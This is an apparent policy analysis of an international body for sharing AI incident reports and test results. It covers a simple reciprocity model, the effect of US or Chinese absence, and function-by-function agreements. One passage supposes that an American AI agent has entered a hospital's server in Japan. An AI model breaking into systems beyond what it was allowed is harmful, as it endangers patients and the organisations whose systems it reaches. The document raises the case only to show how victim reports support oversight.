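Reciprocity holds such an exchange together, and a simple model shows when it works. Suppose that a state values the warnings it receives each year at b, and that sharing its own costs it c. If it keeps sharing, it gains b − c a year. If it stops, it still gains b in the first year, before the others notice, and nothing after that. Let δ be the probability that the arrangement survives from one year to the next. Continued sharing is then worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total, and the state does better by sharing if:

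(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b

This simplifies to δ > c/b. If a state loses 60% as much from sharing as it gains, it needs to believe the arrangement has a better than 60% chance of surviving each year. A government has little reason to be candid if it expects a decisive lead over its rival to make the arrangement worthless within months. Cooperation is more likely to last when states lose little by sharing, which is another reason to begin with urgent warnings and share revealing test results later.

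In the model, the other states would notice if one stopped sharing. That is doubtful when the developer has the only records, so reports from victims become important. If Japan told the body that an American AI agent had entered a hospital's server, and no American report followed, every member would see the gap. Wide membership would therefore help keep the data-rich states honest, even if most members never saw those states' most sensitive reports.

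### If one of them stayed out

| Absent state | What the body could still do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Receive direct warnings from American companies; collect reports from victims; test released models | Most results from before release; American intelligence; reports that only federal agencies hold |
| China | Cover most leading Western models; test Chinese models that anyone can download | Incident data from Chinese developers; a shared channel in a crisis between the two powers |
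| Both | Set a common format; keep a contact list; compare victims' reports; test released models | Most early warning about new capabilities |

American absence would do more damage, but the body would still be of some use. OpenAI and Anthropic want to operate in Europe, Australia and Singapore, so they have reasons to send incident reports there whether or not the United States joins. The European Commission also receives reports on American models under the AI Act, though secrecy rules limit where it can send them. The body would be much less useful for evaluation results, because its members could not test a model until the day of its release, when criminals could start using it too.

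Without China, the body would look much like today's Network. It may be easier to run, since Western members would worry less about espionage. But hospitals and companies in member countries would still use Chinese models, and they would have no one in China to contact if a model caused harm. The US–China channel can't fill this gap for other countries, so the body should at least ask China to name a contact point.

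A state can take part in some functions but not others. The US or China might refuse to share test results but still list an office that answers the phone at night. If each function had its own short agreement, a government could sign the one on contact points in 2027 without accepting the rest. The other members would then have a working channel to that government before the next serious incident, and a record of how often it replied.
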